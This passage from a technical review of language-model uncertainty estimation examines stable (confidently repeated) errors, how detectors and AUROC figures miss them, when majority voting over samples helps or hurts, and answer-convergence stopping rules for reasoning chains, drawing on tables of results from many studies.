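Few developers publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in them. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included some.

### How pooling hides stable errors

A single AUROC averages over every kind of error. Suppose that 30% of a model's errors are stable and 70% are unstable. A score can't tell the stable errors from correct answers, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, but it reaches 0.9 on the unstable ones. If the tester compares both kinds with the same correct answers, the overall figure is just the weighted average:

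$$\text{AUROC}=0.3\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.9=0.78.$$

Someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.78 would probably think the score detected both kinds of error fairly well. The AUROC also changes with the proportion of stable to unstable errors. If a better model made half as many unstable errors and the same number of stable ones, the AUROC would fall to about 0.72, even though the score detected each kind as well as before.

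Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, provide enough counts to see this in real data. They gave 130 prompts to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic ones, drew five samples each time at a temperature of 0.7, and took the majority answer. Their uncertainty score, *answer instability*, is the entropy of the five answers. It predicted errors well:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
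|---|---|---|---|
| All five samples agree | 381 | 40 | 421 |
| Some disagreement | 38 | 61 | 99 |
| Total | 419 | 101 | 520 |

When the samples disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% when they all agreed. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers has 81% coverage and cuts the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5%. Its false acceptance rate is 40%, because 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous. Arana and colleagues say that instability, by design, can't detect these unanimous errors.

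Treating agreement as a yes-or-no score gives an AUROC of about 0.76 for these counts. The AUROC is 0.95 for the unstable errors alone and 0.45 for the stable errors alone. All 421 unanimous answers have an entropy of zero, so the risk–coverage curve starts at 81% coverage, with a selective risk of 9.5%.

Some of the good result comes from 30 prompts that set a rule, such as writing a sentence about the weather without using digits. For these, the "answer" in the entropy calculation was whether the output had followed the rule. A system able to check that could reject the failures without looking at agreement. These prompts account for 30 of the 101 errors, and instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on them. A stable error can at best tie with a correct answer on instability, so if that figure pools the four models, no more than two of the 30 errors were stable. In that case, at least 38 of the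 other 71 errors, more than half, were stable. Those errors came from grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC was only 0.68 and 0.66 respectively.

It ranged by model from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arana and colleagues link GPT-4o's low figure to its small number of errors. That small number explains the wide interval of 0.51 to 0.77, but a larger share of stable errors would also lower the figure.

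Evaluations should therefore report AUROC separately for stable and unstable errors, using the same correct answers for both, and give the number of errors of each kind. A team whose system already requires agreement should also test any additional score on stable answers alone, since the score will be used only on those answers.

### Stable errors and model size

Tan and colleagues did separate the two kinds of error, counting an error as stable if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers, and a manual review of 300 grades found one disagreement.

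These are the error counts on TriviaQA, with the share of errors that were stable:

| Model | Stable errors | Unstable errors | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
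| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

From the smallest to the largest model in each family, unstable errors fell by more than 60%, while stable errors at least doubled. Most of that increase happened among the small models, which rarely give any answer 16 times in a row. Llama's stable errors fell by about a fifth from 8B to 70B, and Qwen's peaked at 7B. For these models, the evidence is solid that stable errors don't reliably fall with scale, but weak that they keep rising. The share of errors that are stable did rise with each increase in model size.

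As Tan and colleagues drew more samples, the count of stable errors dropped steeply at first and leveled off after about ten. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for much stronger ones. The counts also don't give a selective risk, which would require knowing how many correct answers were equally stable.

### How well detectors find stable errors

For the detection test, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each model and data set. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, but the errors were all stable in one set and all unstable in the other. Besides token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy, they tested *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on labeled answers to predict correctness from a model's hidden states (its internal activations).

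The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and the range of drops over all eight combinations of four models and two data sets:

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors | Drop | Drop in all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.187 | 0.15–0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.137 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.421 | 0.33–0.47 |
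| Probe, trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.133 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.08–0.18 |

In the last column, the two probe rows cover probes trained on the same data set as the test and on the other one.

Semantic entropy has by far the largest drop, but this follows mostly from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected stable errors because all the samples agreed, which means an entropy of about zero. They did not select the correct answers that way. Some of those had varied samples and so looked *less* certain than the errors. If every stable error has an entropy of zero, and so does a share $q$ of the correct answers, then

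$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{q}{2}.$$

This figure can't exceed 0.5 unless some stable errors, after agreeing in the 15 samples used to select them, vary in the ten used to calculate semantic entropy. That variation can push it slightly above 0.5. The observed 0.461 is what we would expect if about 92% of the correct answers were also unanimous. Over the eight tests, the figure ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

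The selection also inflates semantic entropy's score on the unstable errors. Each of these errors had at least one sample that disagreed, so its entropy was almost certain to be higher than that of most correct answers. Neither 0.882 nor 0.461 is the score to expect on an ordinary mix of errors.

The drops in the other detectors' performance are more informative, because the researchers didn't select answers by those scores. Token probability is a partial exception, since an answer that appears in all 16 outputs usually has a high probability. P(True) and the probes have no such direct link with agreement, yet they lost accuracy in every test. This suggests that stable errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its outputs. The resemblance is only partial, since probes trained on the same data set still had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors, and adding a probe on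 a second model's activations raised these scores.

A cleaner test would have compared stable errors with *stable* correct answers. Semantic entropy would then score about 0.5 by construction, and the other detectors' scores would show how much each one adds when a system already requires agreement.

### Misconceptions, missing definitions and post-training

Other evaluations suggest that the kind of question matters as much as which score is used. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 11 models using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 and did far better than P(True) or semantic entropy. On ordinary question sets, the probes and the output-based scores performed about equally well. A team that tested semantic entropy only on ordinary questions could easily miss its weakness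 on misconceptions.

These probes may do less well in a live system. Cho and colleagues tested them on correct and incorrect answers that came with the data set, rather than on text the models generated. A probe trained on one data set also performed close to chance on others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several data sets at once raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

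Missing context can similarly make stated confidence worse at flagging errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, one model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66 on three sets of questions about terms whose local definitions it hadn't received. With the definitions, its stated confidence flagged errors well. But the definitions also changed which questions the model got wrong, so the improvement may not mean that its confidence became better.

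Post-training may have a larger effect, as Ding suspected after comparing two finished models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones on 22,267 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones. Post-training also raised the model's confidence in its own text to at least 0.95 on thousands of errors. These errors tended to persist across ten samples at a temperature of 0.7.

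This is much worse than the 0.64 to 0.80 that Arana and colleagues measured on commercial models, which have also had post-training. The questions probably explain part of the difference. The confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were concentrated among little-known subjects, whereas Arana and colleagues used school mathematics, general exam questions and simple writing rules. Treating 0.51 as typical of semantic entropy on modern models would be a mistake.

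### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model might be confidently wrong because it never learned the fact, or learned a false version of it. Two studies excluded these cases and looked for confident errors on questions the model could answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found such errors with two unusual prompts, one of which imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were confident. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with more natural prompts.

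The follow-up counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. All six use the same kind of prompt, with three solved examples. For each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers counted as known, and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

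The team then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Llama had answered "Polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the introduction told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With the most natural introductions, the three models got between 4% and 11% of the known questions wrong.

To decide which errors counted as confident, the researchers used three scores: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the cutoff that produced the fewest mistakes when certain answers were classified as correct and uncertain ones as wrong. They set the cutoffs using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which made them stricter than the natural mix would have.

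Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were still above the cutoff, depending on the model, the data set and the score. Multiplying these shares by the 4% to 11% error rate on known questions suggests that very roughly 0.3% to 5% of those questions got a confident wrong answer. The study's 9% to 43% range leaves out unknown facts, where models make most of their errors, so it isn't a selective risk.

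Six correct answers to one prompt are only a test of stability, so "known" might mean little more than "stable under that prompt". To check, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations in a direction typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. The definition therefore seems to capture more than stability under one prompt, although most of the errors on known facts remained.

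The same confident errors recurred across different introductions more often than chance would predict. With semantic entropy as the score and Natural Questions as the data set, the Jaccard index between the confident errors from two introductions was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made the confidence less informative. About a fifth of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

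Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. The drop was smaller for probes, and training them on a larger share of confident errors helped a little more. For that training, someone must first find and label the confident errors.

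## How often repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

On hard questions, an answer that most samples agree on can be wrong about half the time. Ding's audit contains 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, in 5,300 sets of 50. For each set, one person sampled one model repeatedly on one question with the same prompt. The audit used four-option questions from GPQA Diamond and questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

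On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's repeated samples reached 80% agreement in 77% of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Across all results, the majority answer was wrong in 52%. A system that required 80% agreement would withhold almost a quarter of its answers to lower the error rate by four percentage points, and it would still return about 71% of the wrong answers.

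Agreement was more useful for the smaller models:

| Model | Error rate with no rule | Coverage at 80% agreement | Selective risk | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

The last column treats agreement as the probability of being right. GPT-4.1 does worst because its average agreement was 0.89 but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. The plain GPT-4.1 mini row comes from the same group that ran GPT-4.1. Two other groups ran mini on partly different questions and got selective risks of 39% and 43%, so these figures are accurate to within several percentage points at best.

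The study never prompted GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to do so cut its selective risk from 39% to 28% when the same people used both prompts on the same questions. The 48% figure is therefore probably too high for a system that lets GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning.

Ding also calculated rank correlations between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks.

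### How far to trust the coursework data

Fifty-three people drew the samples as coursework and may have shared code or discussed their prompts, so their results aren't fully independent. The differences between their prompts make the figures noisier but also help show whether an error depends on one particular wording.

The coursework also lacks model versions, so Ding reran 48 of the GPQA questions. The majority answers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on only 63%. GPT-4.1's answers therefore seem to agree with each other more without being more accurate. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement is also a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1. The correlations between agreement and correctness were 0.35 and 0.41, a gap that could easily be chance.

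The shuffling test showed that some of the agreement on GPQA comes from the position of the options. Reordering the options for every sample would remove this cause, but many errors would remain. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a model built to choose among given options, on the same questions with the options in different orders. Among the answers that stayed the same in every order tested, 18% to 22% of the language models' answers and 37% to 38% of Jev's were wrong.

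### Errors that recur across people and providers

Ding calls a result confidently wrong if agreement is at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples are correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who ran them, and on 50% for at least one person. The smaller models were confidently wrong for every person on only 8% to 15% of the questions. A different prompt would therefore have exposed some of GPT-4.1's confident errors, but none of the prompts people tried exposed the errors on that 28% of questions.

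To check whether another company's models make the same mistakes, Ding drew ten samples per question from each of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. An answer was accepted if it reached 80% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 had 42 accepted answers (88% of the questions), and about 15 of them (36%) were wrong. It made 20 errors across all 48 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its accepted answers were wrong.

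GPT-4.1 and Claude often chose the same wrong option. The table uses the 46 questions that both had answered and compares the matches with what chance would produce, given how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
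| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). All four models got the same six questions wrong, and the answer key may be wrong for at least one of them.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, which gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and calculations based on financial tables. The test checked consistency by changing each question instead of resampling it, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text. On the 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess must come from difficulty, because two models will both tend to fail on hard questions even if they share no misconception.

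Agreement between different models is still useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it could identify correct answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. But on six problems, all four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in the wrong format. On a third problem, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the key had 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. The study counts this third case as a genuine shared error, though a tester who cared only about the chemistry might not.

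### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

Bahuguna found that voting hurt 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet raised average accuracy. This can happen when voting helps the other questions by a larger amount. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test. On six questions it is right 15% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, and on the other four it is right 60% of the time. Voting over many samples would lower accuracy to nearly 0% on the six and raise it to nearly 100% on the four, so average accuracy would rise from 33% to about 40%.

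| | Single sample | Large vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six questions | 15% | 0% | −15 points |
| Four questions | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| Average over all ten | 33% | 40% | +7 points |

Voting hurts six questions out of ten and still raises the average, since there was little accuracy to lose on those six.

The 56.6% can sound worse than it is, because a question on which the chance of a correct answer falls from 2% to zero counts the same as one on which it falls by 47 points. For an operator who wants as many correct answers as possible, the average is the better measure, and it favors voting. But the count of harmed questions shows that voting doesn't make every individual answer more likely to be correct.

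The count is fairly reliable for these two models. Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 questions, publicly committed to a prediction that voting would hurt at least a third of questions, and tested it on the other 151. On those 151, the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

The same samples show how often the most common of 64 answers was wrong at each level of agreement:

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Wrong | Llama-3-8B: questions | Wrong |
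|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 66% | 79 | 70% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 72% | 84 | 67% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 47% | 35 | 71% |

Accepting only the top group would lower Qwen's error rate from 63% to 47%, at a coverage of 30%. It would not lower Llama's error rate, but Llama's top group has only 35 questions, and Llama was close to guessing throughout.

### Reasoning and the clustering of wrong answers

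Whether a wrong answer wins the vote depends on how the errors are spread. Althoubi measures this with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another. Then

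$$C=\frac{4\times 3+2\times 1}{6\times 5}=\frac{14}{30}\approx 0.467.$$

Here the wrong answer with four votes beats the correct one, which has two. If the six wrong samples had all differed from each other, the index would have been 0 and the correct answer would have won with its two votes.

The models whose reasoning Althoubi switched on and off were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. Besides GPQA Diamond and AIME, the questions came from MATH-500 and AMC, two more mathematics sets, and MMLU-Pro, a set of general exam questions with up to ten options. The table also gives the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, which Althoubi calls the danger zone:

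| Question set | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Danger zone, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
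| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The median rise in the collision index was 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of the index rising in all of them would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't quite independent, since they involve only two models.

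The choice of questions explains little of the effect. Reasoning leaves fewer questions with errors, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. But the median rise was still 0.12 on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, across the nine comparisons with enough such questions. Most of the individual differences are uncertain, and the evidence for the effect is that they all have the same sign.

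Across all eight model configurations in the study, which also included Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models, voting on MATH-500 corrected about a quarter of errors both with and without reasoning. It added 3.5 points of accuracy without reasoning and 1.1 points with it. The gain was smaller with reasoning because those models had far fewer errors to correct.

Clustered errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions in the danger zone from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, and these two effects roughly cancel. Among danger-zone questions with at least one correct sample, voting rescued 9.8% with reasoning on and 14.4% with it off. A lower rate with reasoning on is what one would expect if clustering does harm, but the difference could be chance.

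### Giving confident samples more votes

Althoubi tested seven methods that give more confident samples more weight in the vote, which could find the correct answer when a wrong one has the most votes if the correct samples are more confident. The tests covered eight model configurations and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations showed a significant improvement over plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce up to 14.

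The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 comparisons, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Any benefit from weighting must be small, at least with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, the largest set, the average improvement was 0.15 percentage points.

Bahuguna offers a partial explanation. A weighted vote needs a score that is higher for the more trustworthy of several conflicting samples *for the same question*, and a score can fail at this even if it is higher for easy questions than for hard ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna measured how much more probable the chosen option letter was than the next most probable letter. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples had odds above about 22,000 to one, compared with 76% of wrong samples. Among samples for the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference between correct and wrong ones. Even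 samples that disagreed with the majority typically chose their letter at odds of hundreds of millions to one. The model's reasoning seems to have already determined the letter by the time the model writes it.

Other confidence scores may do better. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova describe an earlier method, CISC, which weights each sample by the model's own assessment of it. They report that it matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples. According to Bahuguna, the scores tested with CISC distinguished between samples for the same question. The failure of the 280 combinations is therefore good evidence against the seven methods they used, but weaker evidence against weighting in general.

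### Where agreement is useful

Agreement is much more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for judging whether an answer is correct. If 19 of the first 20 samples match, 30 more will almost never change the most common answer. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the samples reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the error rate across the simulated results was 60.3% either way. For GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning prompts, the rule used 82% fewer samples.

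The rule works because it only has to predict the full vote's result. It stops just as readily on a wrong answer as on a right one, and the full vote would have returned that wrong answer too. Bahuguna found similar results with a rule that drew eight samples and continued to 64 only if fewer than 75% matched. It used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote's.

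Sending low-agreement questions to a bigger model worked less well. In Ding's simulation, the best version of this approach got 36% of the answers right, while using GPT-4.1 mini for everything got 40%. Switching to the bigger model, GPT-4.1, didn't help because it was no more accurate on these questions. The result could be quite different with a clearly stronger fallback model.

Agreement can also detect errors well, depending on the questions. For the Qwen3 models, Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500, but only 0.74 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. A trained combination of agreement and five other signals did no better than agreement alone on question sets it had not been trained on. So agreement is a sensible first choice among signals that take little compute, even though it leaves many errors undetected.

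### Newer models

Most of these results come from models well behind the current ones. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 from 2025. The newest models with published counts of stable errors include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them on contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. The task was to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. Each model classified each statement 12 times, three times in each of four request formats.

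GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all 12 times for 28 of 30 statements, and six of those 28 labels were wrong, a selective risk of 21%. Claude Sonnet 5 was unanimous on 25 statements, and only one of those labels was wrong. With so few statements, the 95% interval for Astra's selective risk runs from about 10% to 40%, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the two models.

Three of the language models then judged one statement from each of 93 more contracts. The unanimous label was wrong for 11 of 77 statements (14%) with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 8 of 72 (11%) with GPT-5.6 Terra and 6 of 76 (8%) with Claude Sonnet 5. Single answers from these models were wrong 19%, 20% and 15% of the time, respectively. Unanimous labels were usefully more reliable than single answers, but voting over three requests in different formats changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

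Repeating the same request can fail to help a tester distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received each of the 30 original statements 12 times in the same format, it gave the same label every time, and that label was right for 25 statements and wrong for 5. When the format varied, the labels for three of the 30 statements were no longer unanimous.

The finance study has far more data, though its 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, each changed in up to ten ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 together got 8.7% of the items wrong. Requiring a consistency score of at least 0.8 kept 90% of the answers, of which 5.8% were wrong (the selective risk). These wrong answers made up 60% of all errors. Requiring a perfect score of 1 only reduced the share of all items that were both accepted and wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%.

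### Why the rates differ so much

Selective risk ranges from about 6% to over 70% in these studies, mostly because the questions differ in difficulty:

| Model and questions | Acceptance rule | Error rate with no rule | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | consistency of 0.8 | 9% | 90% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 12 of 12 match | 15% | 82% | 8% |
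| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA Diamond | 80% agreement | 42% | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 80% agreement | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 75% agreement | 63% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 75% agreement | 69% | 18% | 71% |

Keeping only the answers that repeated samples agreed on cut the error rate by about half at most, and in the worst case did not reduce it. A model that is wrong on most questions will therefore usually still have a high selective risk. The rows in the table use different rules for agreement, so small gaps between them mean little.

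Even for one model under one rule, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong depends on how difficult the questions are. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each question in four medical sets. The unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 17.7% and 22.3% of the time on two other sets. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions where the model was barely better than guessing, all eight answers matched on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

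The number of options matters because a model can guess correctly. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a=K+(1-K)c$, so

$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions right in Althoubi's tests. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 18.1% of the answers ($K=0.181$), and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement among repeated samples reached 0.605. With ten options, guesses are right less often, and the limit was at least 0.98 for every model in the study.

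Wrong answers also coincide more easily when a question has only a few options than when the answer can be any of a thousand numbers, as on AIME. The collision indexes for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, were all at least 0.59, while those for AIME were below 0.3. This is probably one reason why agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA in Ding's data.

The error rate also varies by model. On MedQA, the unanimous answers of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model about the size of Qwen3-8B, were wrong 6.2% of the time, less than half of Qwen's rate. Size and price are poor predictors of selective risk, which was higher for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 than for the cheaper models just below them.

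### Wrong answers given instead of declined

Factuality tests often let a model say that it doesn't know, then report how often it gave a wrong answer when it should have declined. This rate is easy to confuse with a stable-error rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10. It answered wrongly in 30 of the 40 cases where it didn't give the right answer, so the rate is 75%. If the test asked each question only once, the results don't show how many of the 30 wrong answers the model would repeat if asked again, which could be all of them or almost none.

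The contract test gives a rough example from a current model. "Not mentioned" was the right label for 42 of the 93 additional statements. Choosing it is a little like declining to answer, since it means the document doesn't settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to give this label in 15% of its responses to those 42 statements. That figure counts single responses, including any unreadable ones, so it can't be compared with the 8% of the model's unanimous labels that were wrong.

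Models that rarely decline to answer also leave more answers for the acceptance rule to reject. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that the frontier models of the time almost never abstained when they should have, and that training for reasoning made this worse.

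## Stopping when the answer within one reasoning chain stops changing

A reasoning model's chain can run to thousands of tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports that in five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the first point where the model, if interrupted, would have given its final answer. An answer-convergence rule tries to avoid those tokens by stopping the chain once the last few interim answers match. To get an interim answer, the software adds a short prompt such as "Final Answer:" to a copy of the text so far and lets the model complete it.

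Three matching interim answers from one chain are much weaker evidence that the answer is right than matching answers from three separately sampled chains. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, three such chains will all be wrong 2.7% of the time. Three interim answers taken 64 tokens apart in one chain could all be wrong nearly 30% of the time, because the second and third depend on almost the same text as the first.

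### Stable so far or stable to the end

A live rule can only compare the current answer with earlier ones. If it requires $W$ matches, it stops at point $j$ when

$$a_{j-W+1}=\dots=a_{j-1}=a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the interim answer at that point. A researcher with the finished chain can compare it with later answers instead. *Settle* calls an answer stable if

$$a_j=a_{j+1}=\dots=a_K=a_T,$$

where $a_K$ is the last interim answer and $a_T$ is the answer at the end of the reasoning.

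In one chain from that study, the model was working out an angle in a pie chart. Its interim answer at token 1,235 was the correct 107 degrees, but it later changed to 106 and then back to 107. Every interim answer from token 1,573 onward matched the last one, but nobody could have known at that point that the answer would not change again.

The researchers also needed hindsight to find that 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's chains reached a correct answer early and kept it.

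### How often the first agreement is wrong

Mo and colleagues generated each chain once, saved it, and then collected the interim answers from copies, so every stopping rule was tested on the same chains and none could affect the reasoning. They started with 1,500 chains, three for each MATH-500 problem, from the 7-billion-parameter model that had given the answer 37 ten times in a row. Their simplest rule stopped at the first three matching answers if none came with a word of doubt such as "wait" or "but".

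The rule stopped 1,477 of the chains, and 49.5% of their answers at that point were wrong. When the same chains ran to the end, 9.3% were wrong. Stopping early saved an average of 3,301 tokens per chain.

Results were worse on a broader set of 684 chains from two models, which included harder competition problems. This time the rule ignored words of doubt. Half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the chain. Only 27.5% of answers were correct at the first agreement, compared with 85.2% at the end of the chain. In the few chains where agreement first appeared around the middle, 77% of answers were correct at that point.

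Agreement at the end of a chain isn't much help either. In the MATH-500 test, the last five interim answers were unanimous in 1,205 chains, and 90.4% of those chains were correct, no better than the 90.7% for all completed chains. In 186 chains, every interim answer was the same, and 97.8% of these chains were correct. But a stopping rule can't identify such chains until they end, and the problems were probably easy.

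### Placeholders

Many of the early matching answers seem to be placeholders, as the repeated 37 may have been. To test this, Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two wordings at the same points in the same chains. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should give it both times. In the first tenth of a chain, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Across all 46,360 points, the two wordings produced correct answers almost equally often, so one badly worded prompt doesn't explain the disagreement.

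Two annotators also read 134 cases in which the interim answers had agreed on something wrong:

| What the annotators found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model had not yet reached an answer | 76 | 56.7% |
| The prompt for an answer had produced an artifact, such as an option letter | 25 | 18.7% |
| The model had settled on a wrong answer | 33 | 24.6% |

Only the last group are settled errors. These cases come from an exploratory run with one model and a short window of matching answers, which is where placeholders are most common. A stricter rule would remove some of the placeholders, so settled errors would probably make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

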